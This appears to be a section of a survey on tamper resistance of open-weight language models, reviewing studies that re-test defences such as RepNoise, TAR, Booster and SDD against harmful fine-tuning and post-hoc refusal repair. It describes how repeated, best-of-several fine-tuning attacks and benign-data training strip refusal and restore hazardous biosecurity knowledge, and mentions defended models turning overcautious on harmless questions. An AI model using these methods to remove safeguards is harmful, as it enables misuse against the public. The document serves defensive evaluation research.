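Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defences whose developers had made unusually strong claims. The first, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat, when protected with RepNoise, still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

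The second, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), first scrambles the model's representations of hazardous knowledge in a similar way and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, claims in its abstract that the method resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the full claim is resistance to up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 kinds of attack. That claim is mainly about knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the developers reported only a marginal benefit for refusal.

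Qi, Wei and colleagues tested RepNoise with the developers' own model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. The published result fell within the range of results from five shuffled runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

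Repeating the attacks also defeated TAR. The model was tested on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third recovered an accuracy of about 45 per cent. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the original model's score.

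An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so a single failed attack is weak evidence of resistance. If an attack works in one run out of three, the chance that at least one of five runs works is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. For the same reason, a safeguard can do well on average over 28 attacks and still be broken by one of them. The TAR developers tested a LoRA attack that largely broke their safeguard, but did not emphasise the result in their claims.

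Both defences also did worse when Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, and small changes to the training settings weakened TAR too. An early version of TAR failed even without training. The model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from about 25 to above 45 per cent when the researchers put them in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but made the model too cautious about harmless biology questions.

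These results suggest that the defences had hidden the models' knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and training on unrelated text restored most of the TAR model's biosecurity score. In two of the attacks that TAR had appeared to resist, the training loss jumped in the first few steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that very large updates had damaged the model, in which case botched training runs were mistaken for successful defences.

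### Measuring resistance along the whole run

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this loses information, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They measure safety and capability every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and multiply them together:

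score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the error rate on biosecurity questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The score is safety multiplied by capability, so a model with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6 scores 0.42. The overall result is in effect the average of this score over the run, so a model must be safe and capable at the same time to do well.

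The model with TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models. Its average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to 8 per cent accuracy on questions where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Its average capability was 0.144, so it had evidently stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly on any subject. A Llama model with another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama of a slightly later version scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test.

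The approach would also work for testing refusal, but only with much more frequent measurements. In several of the experiments on harmful data, refusal collapsed within 50 steps, before the point at which this approach takes its first measurement.

### A weak and a strong dose

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test seven defences that developers can apply before release. They applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then searched for the most harmful result within their usual limit on capability loss. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

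Developers had designed several of these defences for weaker attacks, so the researchers added a fairer test. The weak attack lasted at most 64 steps, and only 2 per cent of its data was harmful. In batches of 16, for example, 64 steps would cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The researchers first searched for the most damaging weak attack on each undefended model, then tuned the settings of two defences against it. They then searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the defended models.

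Against the weak attack, tuning one of the defences, Booster, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster trains a model to learn less from a step of harmful fine-tuning. The benefit varied a lot between models. Booster reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the strong attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every defence on every model, whether or not the defence was tuned.

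The same defence can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the amount of harmful training. The two attacks differ in both length and the share of harmful data, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

### What the defences cost before any attack

A defence applied before release affects every user, including those who never fine-tune the model. The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues downloaded from its developers scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 per cent for the undefended version. Eight points of the loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Guessing scores about 10 per cent, so the model had lost roughly three quarters of its ability above chance (27 of 35 points). The defence lowered the worst harmfulness score after an attack by 0.12, but part of that drop may reflect worse answers, since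 the score also depends on answer quality.

Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage, reducing the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38 and 46 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent, no better than guessing. The average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. That score probably exaggerates the danger, because models this weak couldn't give much real help with anything difficult. But this doesn't make the defences a success, because they left the models too damaged to be useful.

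Careful tuning reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. After tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 8 points instead of 14, and 8 points is still nearly a fifth of the original score.

### Freezing part of the model

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can keep some weights fixed. Lee and colleagues froze the early and middle layers of six models, up to the depth where they had been able to restore refusal, and trained the remaining layers on harmful examples.

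On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, freezing preserved refusal at five and ten harmful examples but not at twenty-five. Without the freeze, five examples removed refusal from this model. With 100 examples, all six models refused at most 3 per cent of harmful requests. In tests with small numbers of harmful examples on four of the models, freezing kept refusal near its original level on two and preserved part of it on the other two. As a control, freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network protected refusal less well on average in all four. The benefit therefore depends on which layers are frozen, not just on training fewer weights.

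Freezing also worked when harmful examples made up a small part of an otherwise ordinary dataset. With five harmful examples in every hundred, Llama refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and still learned its task. With fifteen, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent.

This helps a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it does little against someone who can deliberately add more. An earlier form of the defence, which froze a narrower band of middle layers, had done well when its developers tested it on ordinary data and on data with hidden triggers. Lee and colleagues tested it with openly harmful examples on the four models for which the developers had published which layers to freeze, and refusal rates fell to between 0 and 19 per cent.

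### Making capability fall with refusal

Some researchers accept that an attacker will remove refusal, so they try to make the resulting model useless. In *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer harmful requests with well-written text about something else. They collected harmful requests in 14 categories, paired each request with a good answer to an unrelated question, and used software to replace any answer that was too close in meaning to the request. For example, a request for help with bullying might be paired with a short biography of a novelist. The dataset has about 8,000 pairs.

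The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's previous answers to harmful requests less likely. If those answers are refusals, the model stops refusing. If they are instead good ordinary prose, the attacker has to make the model less likely to write such prose, so its general ability should suffer. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make these answers less likely, so it should do no harm.

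This argument has a gap. Fine-tuning changes the probability of an answer given a particular request, so a model could learn to stop giving biographies in reply to harmful requests and still write good ones when asked. Chen, Lu and colleagues support their view with a theorem about a simplified linear model, but it proves only that general ability falls under some conditions, not that an attacker's training will meet those conditions.

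Harmful fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score of a protected Llama-2-7b-Chat from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent, close to chance, whereas benign fine-tuning raised it to 49.1 per cent. The next table shows the harmfulness rate.

| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| With SDD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The undefended figures are identical to those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so they probably come from that study rather than a new run alongside the defended model. Chen, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a rate of zero means only that no answer received the worst grade. The protected model's average grade was 2.57 out of 5 after 50 examples. Chen, Lu and colleagues do not show in this comparison how much the same harmful training lowered an undefended model's MMLU score, so some of the fall to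 29.3 per cent may not be due to the defence.

TamperBench is a more demanding test because its search discards fine-tuned models that have lost too much capability. If SDD worked as intended, the search would discard every harmful model. Instead, Hossain and colleagues found that the remaining models were nearly as harmful as those without the defence. SDD was one of the four defences that made a difference of no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

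The two results don't directly contradict each other. Hossain and colleagues used newer models, a wider range of attacks and their own version of the defence with its default settings, and they searched for the training settings that did the most harm. SDD may well ruin a model in a typical attack, but an attacker who checks capability can discard the ruined copies and keep looking, and the search shows that usable ones exist.

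### Restoring refusal with one example

The amount of harmful fine-tuning can also affect how well a repair restores refusal afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that edits the fine-tuned weights, and it became less effective as the harmful training got longer. The method in *Safety at One Shot*, a study from January 2026, trains the model again on a single refusal and doesn't seem to have this weakness. It worked on copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Each time, the repair converged within ten epochs, which is at most ten gradient steps because each epoch contains one example.

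On three newer models, the researchers measured the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair still worked when the number of harmful examples was increased to 500 or 1,000. It also preserved the skills that customers had paid to add. After training on arithmetic problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 93.6 per cent of the time. The repair reduced this to zero and left the model's accuracy on arithmetic at 84.7 per cent.

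They measured general ability most fully on models that had trained only on an ordinary task, writing database queries in the language SQL:

| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | SQL task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 0.0% | 45.81 | 7.16 | 14.9 |
| After task training | 15.4% | 45.78 | 7.15 | 99.4 |
| After repair | 0.0% | 45.76 | 7.16 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4.1, original | 0.0% | 86.45 | 8.99 | 97.5 |
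| After task training | 12.4% | 86.40 | 8.96 | 100.0 |
| After repair | 0.0% | 86.38 | 8.95 | 99.8 |

The repair took a minute or two of computing time and lowered MMLU by 0.02 points on both models, far too little to distinguish from chance even on a test of 14,000 questions. Using more refusals improved safety only a little and noticeably reduced performance on the task.

Some refusals work better than others. The researchers used an algorithm to pick the refusal example from 256 candidates. On a Llama-2 model that gave harmful answers to 95.2 per cent of requests, a refusal about one specific subject reduced that rate to between 0.6 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the subject, while general refusals reduced it to 0.3 per cent or less.

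All three models in the first table also ended up safer than they were originally, which may mean they had become too cautious. The study measured usefulness on ordinary tasks and knowledge questions, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive caution would be most visible.

### Fine-tuning services and open weights

The repair is useful only to someone who controls the model after the harmful training. A fine-tuning service can run it on every customer's model before releasing it. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to run the repair, and could undo it with a small amount of further harmful training. Layer freezing has the same limitation, because anyone who downloads the model can unfreeze the layers.

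Services can also use defences that withstand only a small amount of harmful training, since a provider can limit the number of epochs and screen the data. A defence that holds for 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful examples could be worthwhile if the provider keeps customers within both limits. Both are necessary, because a model can become less safe with more training even when the, harmful share stays the same. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that increasing the number of examples in an arithmetic dataset, with the harmful share fixed at 20 per cent, made models more accurate at arithmetic but less safe.

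Nguyen and colleagues argue that a defence fixed before fine-tuning may fail if the fine-tuning uses many steps or a high learning rate. Their method therefore continues during the customer's fine-tuning. It first trains the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients when fine-tuning starts, then gives less weight to examples that look harmful as fine-tuning proceeds. Only a provider that controls the fine-tuning process can use this method.

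Casper and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data more promising for open-weight models, and Casper estimates that this improves resistance about tenfold. Filtering out whole areas of science can leave a model without the knowledge to help with a weapon, but the evidence they review suggests that filtering does not make simpler tendencies such as refusal more durable. A model without that knowledge can also still use a textbook or scientific paper that someone gives it, so filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.
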